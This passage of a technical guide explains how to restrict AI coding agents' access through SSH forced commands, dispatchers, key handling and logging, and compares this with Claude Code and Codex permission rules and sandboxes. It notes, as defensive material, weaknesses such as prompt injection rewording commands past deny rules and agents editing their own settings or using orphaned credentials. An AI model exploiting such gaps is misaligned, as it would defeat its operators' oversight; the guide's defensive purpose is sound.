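Other tools each guard a single program and interpret its arguments, so they can enforce limits that a general filter can't express, such as "only this directory" or "no deletions".

rrsync comes with rsync, a widely used program for copying files between machines. It ties a key to one directory, so `command="rrsync -ro results"` lets the client read the directory `results` and nothing else. The option `-wo` allows only writing, and `-no-del` and `-no-overwrite` protect the files that are already there. According to rsync's manual, rrsync accepts only a subset of rsync's options and rejects one of them because it would let the client send further options that rrsync couldn't check.

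`borg serve` is the server side of the backup program BorgBackup. It can limit a key to one repository, which is a store of backups. BorgBackup's *borg serve* also describes a set of permissions, including `--permissions=no-delete`, which lets a client add new backups but not delete or overwrite old ones. This suits an agent that runs backups, because even a hijacked agent couldn't destroy the earlier copies. `borg serve` accepts only harmless settings from the client's command line, such as how much detail to log and how long to wait for a lock.

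An older BorgBackup option, `--append-only`, doesn't do the same thing, despite its name. The manual for version 1, Debian's *borg serve*, explains that it affects only how the repository stores data, and the client can still run the delete and prune commands and read everything. An administrator should check what an option forbids before relying on its name.

Git, the most common version control system, includes a restricted shell called git-shell. It is a login shell rather than a key option, so it applies to every login to the account. It permits only a few server-side commands, listed in Git's manual, mainly those used to push and fetch code. It also runs any program in the `git-shell-commands` directory, so it can serve as a simple dispatcher for other jobs. That directory is in the account's home directory and needs the same protection as `authorized_keys`.

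git-shell has no rules about who may use which repository. gitolite adds them, and it is a good example of one dispatcher serving many keys. Everyone logs in to the same account, but each person's key has a forced command that contains their name, as in `gitolite-shell sitaram`. gitolite takes the name from that line, reads the repository and the type of access from the original command, and looks up the combination in its configuration.

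The original command doesn't show which branches a push will change, since the client sends that information later. Gitolite therefore uses a small program that Git runs just before updating each branch, which makes a second check and can stop the update. A dispatcher can only check what is in the request, so other limits have to be enforced where the change takes place.

GitLab, a service that hosts source code, uses the same design on a large scale. Its dispatcher accepts only predefined Git commands, then calls the main application to check whether the user may access the repository. GitLab also lets each user run a given command at most 600 times per minute on any one project.

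### Programs with too many options

All these tools are less effective when the client can choose options for a powerful program. An option can make the program write to a different file, load another configuration or start a second program. Allowing the program without restricting its options allows all of this, along with any option that a later version adds.

rsync shows the scale of the problem. The authprogs manual lists more than a hundred of its options, of which authprogs can check about two dozen, and calls full support "a moving target". A general filter is worse off still, because it sees only text. Someone once asked how to stop a sudo rule for one directory from reaching others, and Miller (2010), in *Sudo with directory allows .. to be added*, answered that sudo doesn't know whether a command's arguments are file names at all.

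Filters written for a specific program can have flaws too. Tridgell (2026) announced a new version of rsync on 12 August in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*. FreeBSD's list of the flaws that version fixes includes a high-severity one in rrsync, which could let a client out of its directory. An optional rsync add-on for gitolite had a similar problem. It should have accepted only four options but let others through, according to Debian's *CVE-2018-20683*. Most home-made scripts would probably do worse, so these flaws aren't a reason to avoid the tools, but filters need updates like any other software.

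The restricted shell rssh allowed several file-transfer programs and tried to block their dangerous options. People kept finding new ways around it, and in January 2019 its developer, Derek Martin, declared it "insecurable, and unmaintained". Russ Allbery, who maintained the Debian package, quoted Martin in *rssh Vulnerability* (2019) and agreed. Debian removed rssh from its development version that March (*News for package rssh*).

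Allbery wrote on SourceForge's *rssh-discuss Mailing List for rssh* that even a list of permitted options was hard to draw up, because many programs use complicated and undocumented options when they run as servers. These options can also change without warning. Cedar Backup's *Securing Password-less SSH Connections* describes a filter that allowed three exact `scp` commands for copying backups. When Debian changed how `scp` works, the filter no longer recognised the requests. The developer fixed this by making `scp` use its old protocol. A hurried administrator might instead have permitted the new command, which starts a general file-transfer server and would have exposed every file the account could reach.

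For his own backups, Allbery considered a much simpler tool, in effect an ordinary forced command, that would ignore the client's command and always run rsync with the same standard options. A dispatcher can similarly fix part of the command for each of its actions. For example, `systemctl` can stop services and shut down the whole machine, but `ops-gate` supplies `restart` itself and lets the agent choose only between `web` and `queue`.

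## Giving the key to an agent and checking that the limit holds

After setting up the dispatcher and the key line, the administrator still has to decide where the agent runs, who holds the private key and how to detect a failure of the limit. A few people have published set-ups for AI agents that cover some of these decisions. They describe what they built but did not measure how well it works.

### Three published set-ups

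A May 2026 post on the vxlabs blog describes the simplest setup. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine called the host, and reaches the host only through a dispatcher. A design like this can allow the agent wide freedom inside the container, because most mistakes made there don't affect the host. But anything else the container shares with the host, such as a folder, gives the agent another way to reach the host that the dispatcher doesn't control.

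*Scoped privileged-command key (SSH forced-command allowlist)* describes a key for servers that run virtual machines. It appeared in August 2026 on a Ghanaian university's Git server and lists an AI agent, "Agent Alpha", as its author. The key lets an agent copy one fixed template to one numbered virtual machine, add or enlarge disks up to a ceiling, change a few start-up settings, start the machine and check its status. The forced command is a wrapper script that rejects any request containing a character outside a short list, then compares the request word by word with the permitted forms. None of those forms can destroy a machine. A separate program must also approve each change.

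The weak point seems to be the connection between the approval program and the wrapper. The wrapper isn't described as checking for an approval, so anyone who holds the key could perhaps skip the approval program and run the permitted commands anyway. If the disk limit applies to each request rather than to the total, repeated requests could also fill the storage. The key line uses the older options instead of `restrict`, and it leaves the account's login script enabled. A person should read the wrapper before relying on it, although the fact that an agent wrote up these restrictions for agents doesn't disqualify them.

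Agent Sandbox's *Containarium SSH Sandbox Example* is for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Most agents reach a container there with a credential for the cluster. In this example, the agent has just an SSH key that works only at a gateway. The gateway uses the user name to choose a container and logs in to it with a second key that the agent never holds. The container's SSH server then makes every session run one program, a tool server that offers functions the agent can call.

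According to the example's documentation, the key can start that program "and nothing else", but the agent can still run shell commands through the program's `shell_exec` function. The forced command determines where the agent works, and the container has to limit what the agent does there. One setting confines the file functions to a single directory, but it presumably has no effect on shell commands.

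The developers list several things to fix before real use. The container can reach the cluster's network unless someone adds a rule against it. The gateway can read every secret stored in its part of the cluster, so it should have a part to itself. To keep the demonstration short, the developers also left out the check that the gateway has reached the right container, so someone could intercept the connection. The design also gives a hijacked agent access to both of the demonstration's containers, because the same agent key opens both.

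### A separate account and key

Shlegeris's agent logged in with his own keys, so the server could not treat it differently from him. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, warns against sharing credentials like this because it leaves nobody clearly accountable for an action. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates the agent.

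Giving the agent its own key is enough for sshd to apply a separate limit to it. The agent should also have its own account at each end of the connection.

An agent running under a person's account can read that person's files, including any other private keys. Even if the agent is given a restricted key, it could log in with its owner's unrestricted one by accident, because `ssh` automatically tries the keys it finds in ssh-agent, the program that holds a user's keys, according to OpenBSD's manual.

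An account on the server that only the agent uses needs no password and no files of its own. All the log entries for that account are from the agent's activity, and an administrator can shut the account down without interrupting anyone else.

### Who holds the private key

The simplest place to keep the key is a file that the agent's account can read. NIST's 2015 report on SSH found that keys for automated jobs usually sit on disk unencrypted, since nobody is there to type a passphrase, and that fetching the passphrase from a secure store adds little protection.

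A key file that an AI agent can read carries an extra risk. The `ssh` program can use the key without showing it to the model, but if the agent opens the file itself, the key becomes part of the text the model receives and may end up in conversation histories and logs. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends ssh-agent for this reason.

ssh-agent keeps the unlocked key in memory and listens on a socket, a local connection point that other programs can find through the variable SSH_AUTH_SOCK. When the AI agent runs `ssh`, the client sends the login data to the socket, and ssh-agent signs it and returns the signature. The key itself never crosses the socket. This hides the key only if the agent can't also read the original file, or if a passphrase protects that file.

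Docker applies the same method to its sandboxes, which are small virtual machines for coding agents. If SSH_AUTH_SOCK is set on the host, Docker forwards the socket into the virtual machine. Programs inside can then request signatures, but the private keys stay on the host. The gateway in Agent Sandbox's example does something similar for the second key. For web requests, Anthropic advises using a proxy to add credentials.

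All of these arrangements stop a hijacked AI agent from copying the key and using it later from another machine, but they don't prevent misuse. The server receives a valid signature whether the agent holds the key or only requested the signature. ssh-agent can't filter requests by command either, since it signs during login, before the client has sent a command. As long as the AI agent can reach the socket, it can log in and do whatever the key permits.

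Any program that can open the socket can also use the keys in ssh-agent. OpenBSD's manual page for *ssh-agent* warns that the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". *Giving coding agents ssh access* acknowledges this risk and suggests running the AI agent in a sandbox with its own ssh-agent, which holds only limited keys. This is much better than forwarding a developer's everyday socket, which may give access to every server the developer uses.

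The benefit of hiding a key depends on what the key can do. A thief gains almost nothing from a key that can only be used to check free disk space, but an attacker who can get signatures from a root key for five minutes may not need to steal it. An administrator who has time either to hide the key or to restrict it, but not both, should restrict it.

ssh-agent can set some limits of its own when a person adds the key:

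```
ssh-add -t 1h -c -h ops@server ops_agent
```

Here `-t 1h` makes ssh-agent remove the key after an hour, instead of keeping it indefinitely by default. `-c` requires a person to confirm each use, and `-h` allows the key only for logins to `ops@server`.

The person confirms a login rather than a specific command, so with a dispatcher they don't know which of the permitted requests they are approving, and one connection can carry many requests. OpenBSD's *ssh-add* describes a gap in the destination limit. If ssh-agent's socket has been forwarded to a remote machine, an attacker there can forward it again and use the key from another machine, but only to log in to a permitted destination.

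### Testing requests

Before the agent gets the key, someone should try it from the machine where the agent will run. The test must use that key and no other:

```
ssh -F none -o IdentitiesOnly=yes -i ops_agent ops@server 'status web'
```

`-F none` makes `ssh` ignore the tester's own settings, and `IdentitiesOnly=yes` stops it from trying other keys. Without them, the tester might log in with an administrator's key, which wouldn't test the limits on the agent's key.

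For `ops-gate`, the dispatcher for the online shop, six requests make a reasonable first test:

| Request | Expected result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| `status web` | "active", exit status 0 | The key and the dispatcher work |
| `restart db` | Refusal, exit status 126 | A service outside the restart list |
| `logs web 501` | Refusal, exit status 126 | A number just over the limit |
| `logs web 200 now` | Refusal, exit status 126 | An extra word |
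| `status web; id` | Refusal, exit status 126 | A second command after a permitted one |
| No request | Refusal, exit status 126 | An interactive login |

The tester should put each request in quotation marks. Otherwise their local shell would run `id`, and the output would look like a breach of the server.

The exact exit status matters because `ssh` returns 255 when the connection or login fails, so a mistyped key name would make all five forbidden requests look refused. The permitted request comes first to confirm that the key works. The virtual-machine note recommends testing every refusal before any permitted command, which makes sense there because most of its permitted commands change something. If a key allows a harmless request, such as checking a status, it is better to start with that and leave the restarts until the refusal tests have passed.

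Agent Sandbox's example includes a test script that opens a session with the tool server and checks the reply. This confirms that the intended connection works, but an administrator adopting the design would have to add tests to check that other kinds of access are blocked.

### Testing forwarding

A forced command doesn't stop forwarding, so forwarding needs its own test. The quickest one asks the server to connect to its own SSH port:

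```
ssh -F none -o IdentitiesOnly=yes -i ops_agent -W 127.0.0.1:22 ops@server
```

If forwarding is open, the server's SSH greeting appears, a line starting with "SSH-2.0". If it is closed, the client reports that the server prohibited the connection. Port 22 is a good target because something is listening there on most servers. With an unused port, the test would fail whether or not forwarding was open.

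OpenBSD's *forcecommand.sh* (2023), one of OpenSSH's own tests, includes a similar precaution. It first downloads a file with no forced command in place, and later checks that a forced command stops the same download. For forwarding, the tester can run the command above with an unrestricted key and confirm that the greeting appears. If it doesn't, something else is blocking the connection, and the restriction on the agent's key hasn't been tested.

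Forwarding also works in the other direction, with the server listening on a port and relaying connections to the client:

```
ssh -F none -o IdentitiesOnly=yes -i ops_agent -N \
    -o ExitOnForwardFailure=yes -R 9000:127.0.0.1:22 ops@server
```

This command should exit at once with an error. If it keeps running, the server has accepted the request.

### Inspecting the configuration

Tests cover only the requests that someone thought to try. The next step is to read the settings that sshd would apply to the agent, which may come from several files and Match blocks. The `-G` option prints the result, and `-C` describes the connection, as OpenBSD's server manual explains:

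```
sshd -G -C user=ops,host=agent.example,addr=192.0.2.10
```

The first line to check is `forcecommand`, because any program named there overrides the command set in the agent's key line. `disableforwarding` and `permittunnel` show what the server allows besides running commands. `authorizedkeysfile` shows where the server looks for keys, and `passwordauthentication` shows whether a client could log in with a password instead of a key.

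This output doesn't include the options in authorized_keys, so the administrator has to read that file as well. It also shows the current configuration files, but the running server may still be using an older version. After changing the configuration, the administrator should reload sshd before repeating the tests.

An upgrade is another reason to repeat the checks. The two fixes to `restrict` in 2026 changed what the same key lines allowed, which nobody could have seen by reading the lines.

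### Recording every request

sshd logs each successful login with the account, the client's address and port, and the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key. By default it doesn't log the original command. The dispatcher has to do that, and the version of `ops-gate` shown earlier logs the request without saying who sent it.

A small change fixes this. With the agent's name added after `ops-gate` in the key line, the dispatcher can log it along with SSH_CONNECTION, a variable in which sshd records both ends of the connection:

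```python
client = os.environ.get("SSH_CONNECTION", "")
syslog.syslog(f"{sys.argv[1]} [{client}] "
              + ("run " if command else "refuse ")
              + repr(request[:200]))
```

An entry then looks like this:

```
ops-agent [192.0.2.10 50412 198.51.100.7 22] run 'logs web 200'
```

The second number, 50412, is the client's port. sshd's log entry for the login contains the same number next to the key's fingerprint, so an investigator can trace the request to that key. The six test requests should have left six entries, one marked "run" and five marked "refuse". The forwarding tests leave none because they never start the dispatcher, so sshd's log is worth collecting too.

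The agent's account must not be able to edit these records. The virtual-machine note uses an append-only log file. A copy on another machine is safer, since it survives if someone takes over the server.

Even a complete log records only what the agent asked for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions in a form that nobody can alter. For now, the practical option is to keep the agent's own record of its task and tool calls and match it to the server's log by timestamp. That record is less trustworthy than the server's because it comes from the agent's side.

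### Expiry and rotation

NIST's 2015 report gives the fullest official advice on keys for automated jobs. It describes a cycle that starts with a written request naming the command, the machine it will come from, the purpose and a responsible person. Someone in charge of the system's security approves the request, and an authorised person installs the key. The organisation then reviews the access regularly and removes it when the job ends.

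The report is eleven years old, and NIST's listing for it names no successor. Newer work on agents hasn't yet produced equivalent instructions. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but they don't answer. According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 responses. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and was still asking for more. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the draft had "AI".)

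NIST's older advice to give every key a maximum lifetime also works well for agents. The lifetime depends on how sensitive the system is and where the key is stored, and NIST gives actual lengths in a separate publication. Its newer post adds that many agents exist only briefly and that their credentials should be equally short-lived. An agent that needs a server for one afternoon should have a key that expires that evening. For a permanent agent, the expiry date reminds someone to decide whether the agent still needs access.

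The safest way to rotate a key (replace it with a new one) is to add a second line with the new key and the same options, run the tests with the new key, switch the agent over, and delete the old line once the old key's fingerprint no longer appears in the log. The most likely mistake is pasting in the new public key without the options, which gives that key full access to the account.

NIST recommends replacing a key early if someone may have copied it, and when an administrator who managed it leaves or changes jobs. For AI agents, it seems sensible to treat a private key that appears in a conversation history as copied, even if the only known reader is the model.

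### Revoking a key

Stopping ssh-agent prevents new logins through its socket. Connections that are already open continue, because ssh-agent takes part only in the login, and any other copy of the key still works. *Giving coding agents ssh access* therefore overstates the effect when it argues that stopping ssh-agent ends all of the AI agent's access instantly, with no need to replace the key.

Revocation therefore has to happen on the server. The administrator deletes the key's line and, if the key may appear in other accounts, adds it to the file named by sshd's RevokedKeys setting, which blocks it for every account on that machine. The administrator then ends the account's running processes to close its open connections, which is simple if only the agent uses the account. Finally, the administrator looks for anything the agent could have left behind, such as a second key.

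Forgotten keys are common. NIST reported in 2015 that some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access, often with far more power than the job required. It suggested finding unused keys by watching the logs for six to twelve months, long enough to include disaster-recovery tests and other rare jobs. AI agents make this clean-up more urgent because, as NIST warns in a newer post, an agent may use orphaned credentials it comes across to gain more access.

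### Signs that the scope is widening

A limit that passed every test at setup may be much looser within months, usually because of small changes that each had a good reason. NIST recommends comparing every key on every server, including its restrictions, with its recorded approval and raising an alert about any difference. For one agent, it can be enough to compare the live key line, dispatcher and sudo rules with approved copies every night.

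| Sign | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| A key line has lost an option, or has no matching approval | authorized_keys |
| The agent's key also appears in another account or on another server | A search for its fingerprint |
| A ForceCommand now overrides the key's own command | The output of `sshd -G` |
| An argument that came from a fixed list now accepts free text | The dispatcher |
| The agent connects from an unfamiliar address | sshd's log |
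| A key for a test system also opens a live one | Approvals for both systems |
| The agent's account on the server holds private keys for other machines | The account's files |

The last sign matters because such keys let an intruder move from one server to the next. NIST advises against giving one account both incoming and outgoing keys unless it really needs both.

Refused requests are harder to interpret. A sudden increase could mean that someone has hijacked the agent, that a new model phrases its requests differently, or that the job now needs an action nobody permitted. If operators always give in to the temptation to permit whatever the agent keeps requesting, the agent in effect decides what it may do. The virtual-machine note treats each addition to the list of permitted actions as a change that needs its own review. Giving each addition an expiry date would also help, since temporary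 exceptions tend to become permanent.

Correcting differences automatically is riskier than reporting them. NIST cautions that an automatic fix may disable something important, such as a key that a colleague added during an emergency. Alerting the person who approved the agent's access is usually enough, provided they still work there.

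## How permission rules in coding agents compare

Coding agents limit tool calls with permission rules, which are patterns in the product's settings that allow a call, refuse it or make the product ask a person first. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have such rules for shell commands. A forced command runs in place of whatever the client requested, whereas a permission rule determines whether the requested command can run.

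### How Claude Code decides

A developer who wants an agent to stage changes in git but never publish them could write these settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git add *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and the parentheses hold a pattern for the command's text. The `*` matches any text, including spaces. A pattern without a `*` matches only that exact command.

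According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. More specific rules get no priority, so if someone denies `aws *` and allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code refuses `aws s3 ls`.

Small slips in a pattern can change what it allows. `Bash(git log *)` allows one git subcommand, while `Bash(git *)` allows all of them. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls`, which lists files, but without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program.

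Claude Code removes certain wrappers from a command before comparing it with the permission rules, so a rule for `npm test` still matches `timeout 30 npm test`. If the model sets a variable in front of a command, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of harmless ones. As a result, Claude Code may ask the user for approval unnecessarily, but it is less likely to run an unwanted command.

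If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user, except about a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat`. In auto mode, a second model reviews the action. Another mode refuses any action that would otherwise require asking the user, and another runs the command without asking. Anthropic recommends the last mode only inside a container or virtual machine.

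### How Codex decides

Codex compares commands word by word instead of as text. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule has a pattern such as `["git", "push"]`, and Codex checks whether the command's list of arguments begins with those words. A position in the pattern can hold alternatives, as in `["view", "list"]`, but there are no wildcards. Each word has to match in full, so a rule for `ls` can't match `lsof`.

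The same two rules look like this in Codex:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "add"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "forbidden")
```

The third possible decision is `prompt`, which means Codex asks the user. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. This has the same effect as Claude Code's fixed order, so in both products, adding a rule that refuses something can only tighten the limits. In sshd, however, a later ForceCommand can loosen the limit on a key.

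Codex, by contrast, normally runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces, and its rules decide which commands may run outside it. An `allow` rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without the user's approval. A command that matches no rule can still run inside the sandbox. If it needs to go beyond the sandbox, Codex asks the user under the default settings.

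If a rule doesn't state a decision, Codex treats it as `allow`. Someone who writes a pattern for a dangerous command and forgets to add the decision has therefore permitted that command everywhere on the machine. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, so it's safer to state the decision in every rule.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes two of the allow rules OpenAI's engineers use. The first lets Codex view and list pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. The second covers `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a Kubernetes cluster. These resemble the status and log requests that the dispatcher `ops-gate` accepts, but the rules match only a prefix and leave the rest of the command open. A test can try every request that `ops-gate` permits, but `kubectl get` covers any type of object the developer's credentials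 can read, perhaps including stored passwords. A reviewer therefore needs to know the program as well as the rule.

### One compound command

Suppose the model proposes this line, in which `&&` tells the shell to run the second command if the first succeeds:

```
git add . && git push
```

Claude Code splits the line at `&&` and checks both parts. `git add .` matches the allow rule and `git push` matches the deny rule. A deny rule applies to the whole line if any part matches it, so neither command runs.

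Codex also splits the line into `["git", "add", "."]`, which gets "allow", and `["git", "push"]`, which gets "forbidden". It applies the stricter decision to the whole line and blocks it.

If nobody wrote a rule for `git push`, neither product extends the permission for `git add` to a `git push` on the same line. Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user whether to run the line, and if the user chooses not to be asked again, it saves a new rule for `git push` alone. Codex doesn't automatically run the line outside the sandbox, and inside it `git push` would fail because network access is off by default. `git add` also has to run outside the sandbox because, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox makes git's own folder read-only.

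If a client sent the same line to an SSH server with the disk-check key, sshd would run `df -h` instead. With the `ops-gate` key, the dispatcher would refuse the line because it fits none of the three permitted forms. Neither sshd nor the dispatcher has to parse `&&`, but Claude Code and Codex do, because they pass the line to a real shell if they approve it and must split it the same way the shell does.

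Shell syntax is complicated, so both products are cautious with complex commands. If Claude Code can't fully analyse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it doesn't count the command as read-only, and in Manual mode it asks the user. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it is a simple chain of plain words. If the line uses more advanced features, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell, so rules for the commands inside it don't match.

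This is safe for an allow rule, because the line only loses its automatic permission. But a rule that forbids one of those commands also stops matching, so the only remaining limits are the sandbox and the approval needed to leave it. An example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* covers such cases with a rule that requires approval for the shells themselves.

### Taking a tool away

Another method is to hide a tool from the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names `Bash` without a pattern removes the tool from the model's context. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has separate options for this. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes `--available-tools`, which limits the model to the listed tools, and `--excluded-tools`, which removes the listed ones. If someone uses both, Copilot CLI applies only `--available-tools`.

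A second pair, `--allow-tool` and `--deny-tool`, works more like the permission rules in the other two products. One of GitHub's examples combines both kinds. It leaves the model five tools, which run shell commands and view, edit and search files, and then allows every git command except `git push`. The denial overrides the general permission for git, and would override even `--allow-all`. GitHub says Copilot can then edit and commit code but can't reach the internet. That seems too strong. The web tools are gone, but a general shell usually offers other ways to do what a removed tool did. In this example, the model can still run `git fetch`, which normally contacts a remote server.

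### The three side by side

| | Forced command | Claude Code rule | Codex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is stored | authorized_keys, sshd_config or a certificate | Settings files of the user, the project or an administrator | `.rules` files of the user or project, or an administrator's requirements |
| Who enforces it | sshd on the server | Claude Code | Codex |
| What it is matched against | Nothing, though a dispatcher can check the original command | The command's text | The first words of the argument list |
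| What happens when nothing matches | The forced command runs; a dispatcher refuses | The permission mode decides | The command stays in the sandbox or needs approval |
| Whether it covers other programs on the machine | Any program that logs in with the key | No | No |
| Whether the agent can change it | Not if the account can't write to the list of keys | Edits need approval in Manual mode; the sandbox blocks them from shell commands | The sandbox blocks edits by default |

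The main difference is in the second row. A forced command takes effect on another machine, or at least in another account, and replaces the agent's request. A permission rule filters requests inside the agent's own software, which could carry them out if the filter let them through.

A permission rule therefore applies to the product, not the credential. If a developer denies `ssh` in Claude Code and then starts a different agent on the same laptop, that agent can still use the same private key, as can a script or a thief. Shlegeris's agent was his own program, so no rule in a commercial product would have applied to it.

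The software that enforces the rule also runs as the user, as does anything the user adds to it. Claude Code accepts mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside it. If the computer has no administrator settings and the user isn't logged in through one of Anthropic's business plans, a mod can approve a tool call that a deny rule would otherwise block. This may be reasonable for a plugin that the user chose to trust. sshd gives the client no comparable way to install an exception.

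An organisation can set permission rules that its users can't override. In Claude Code, no other settings file or command-line option can override a permission rule in the managed settings. In Codex, an administrator's rules can only forbid a command or require approval for it. But if the organisation distributes those rules through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex applies them on what OpenAI calls a "best-effort basis". If Codex can't download the rules and has no valid saved copy, it starts without them. A copy in the computer's system folder doesn't depend on the download, and with a forced command the client has no rules to download.

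Permission rules do have advantages over forced commands. They cover work on the developer's own machine, which a forced command on a remote server can't restrict. They can also pause to get the user's approval, while sshd can only run its command. And they can give the agent a reason for a refusal. A Codex rule may include a justification that suggests an alternative, such as using `rg` instead of `grep`, and a user who rejects a command in Claude Code can type a reason for the model to read. An agent that requests a restart over SSH and gets a disk report from the forced command has much less information about why it didn't get the restart.

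### Obedience and habit

Neither a forced command nor a permission rule depends on the model following instructions. A project's CLAUDE.md file can tell the model not to publish code. According to Anthropic, such instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If text on a web page leads the model to try `git push`, a deny rule for that command still applies.

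Permission rules depend on how the model words its commands, because the agent compares each rule with text the model writes. Most programs accept the same instruction in several forms. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny or ask rule covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A new model that words commands differently could make a rule less effective even if nobody edits the rule. An attacker who uses prompt injection can also influence the wording.

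Rules about arguments are weaker still, and Anthropic calls them "fragile". Its example is a pattern meant to restrict `curl`, a program that downloads web pages, to addresses on GitHub. The pattern misses several ordinary ways of writing such a request, and the address in the command can redirect to a different one. Anthropic recommends blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the model a separate web tool with a list of permitted domains.

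Copilot CLI has a similar weakness with files. It picks out the parts of a shell command that look like paths and checks them against the permitted directories. GitHub warns that this detection has limitations.

A failed match matters more in a deny rule than in an allow rule. If an allow rule fails to match, the user gets an extra permission prompt. If a deny rule fails to match, the other rules and the permission mode decide what happens. A cautious mode still prompts the user, but a command covered by a broader allow rule runs without a prompt. Allowing all of git and denying `git push`, as in GitHub's example, therefore relies entirely on the deny rule to block pushes. It's better to allow only `git add`, `git commit` and whatever else the agent needs, and to keep the deny rule for `git push` as a second barrier.

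Even when a permission rule matches a command exactly, it's hard to tell from the match what the command will do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the company's AI Red Team, points out that an agent's software can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control any programs the command then starts. For example, an allowed `npm test` runs whatever is in the project's test files, which the agent may have just written.

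### Testing a rule

Codex has a useful feature for catching mistakes in patterns. A rule can carry examples of commands it should match and commands it should not:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Reading pull requests changes nothing.",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888", "gh pr list"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 7888"],
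)
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line program. Codex checks the examples when it loads the file. If someone later shortens the pattern to `["gh", "pr"]`, which would also permit merging, the `not_match` example fails and Codex catches the mistake before the rule takes effect. The examples also show later readers what the author meant.

These tests, like the refusal tests for `ops-gate`, cover only the cases someone thought of. They also test one rule at a time, so a rule can pass even though a broader one in another file permits the command. `codex execpolicy check` tests a command against several rule files together and reports the strictest decision and the matching rules. It makes sense to run it on a few commands that must never be allowed, and again after an update. In May 2026, OpenAI still marked the rules as experimental and warned that they may change.

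Claude Code warns about an allow rule that has a `*` before the subcommand, and about a deny or ask rule whose tool name it doesn't recognise. These warnings catch typing errors, but not a valid pattern that differs from the one its author wanted.

Both products also add a rule when a user approves a command permanently. Claude Code writes it to the project's local settings, and Codex writes it to a file in the user's home directory. Codex may also propose the rule's prefix, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully. NVIDIA recommends never saving approvals for actions that break the sandbox's limits, since one legitimate approval can permit a later attack. Few developers would put up with answering the same question every time, so a workable compromise is to include these files in the regular comparison with approved copies, along with the key lines and the dispatcher.

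### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a process can open and which connections it can make, without interpreting the command that started it. Every program the process starts inherits those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes this as trusting "enforced limits" and not only the agent's intentions. If the agent writes a destructive test file and runs `npm test`, the permission rule checks only a harmless-looking command, but the sandbox still keeps the test from deleting files outside the project.

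A sandbox is closer to a forced command than a permission rule is, because its limits don't depend on how the model phrases its request. NVIDIA argues that such limits should make rules about commands redundant, although the rules remain useful in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes with much the same tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The Codex sandbox is on by default, limits writing to the project and temporary folders, and blocks the network. Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. According to Anthropic, commands can then write to the project and a temporary folder, and each new internet domain needs approval.

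Claude Code and Codex also behave differently when the sandbox can't work. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, but it exits at startup if the user or an administrator has set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer form of the Codex settings, says that Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is better for an agent that works unattended. Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, with approval required in most modes, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is `false`.

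Claude Code and Codex are both weakest at restricting what the agent can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. An administrator can block particular files, and a private SSH key should be among the first. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read nearly anything on a computer regardless of its configuration. By July, OpenAI's documentation described profiles that deny access to chosen files or folders, but still labelled them beta. Anyone who depends on such a profile should first test it by placing a harmless file in a forbidden folder and asking the agent to read it.

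The sandbox also covers only part of the agent. In Claude Code it applies to shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, written for the university's staff and students, calls it "the most common mistake" to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A file that must stay private therefore needs both a permission rule and a sandbox setting. For fully unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine also isolates the file tools and helper programs.

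A sandbox can also protect the rules from the agent. An agent that can edit its own settings can give itself new permissions, just as an account that can write to authorized_keys can remove the restrictions on its key. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to its settings files, and making an exception for a single path doesn't override the block. Codex makes the `.codex` folder in a project read-only, and the user's own rules are stored outside the project, where commands can't write by default. NVIDIA says such files should be off limits to the agent even if the user would approve the change. Neither product's ordinary settings are that strict in every mode, and the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts also skips those for editing its settings.

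### Using a restricted key from inside a sandbox

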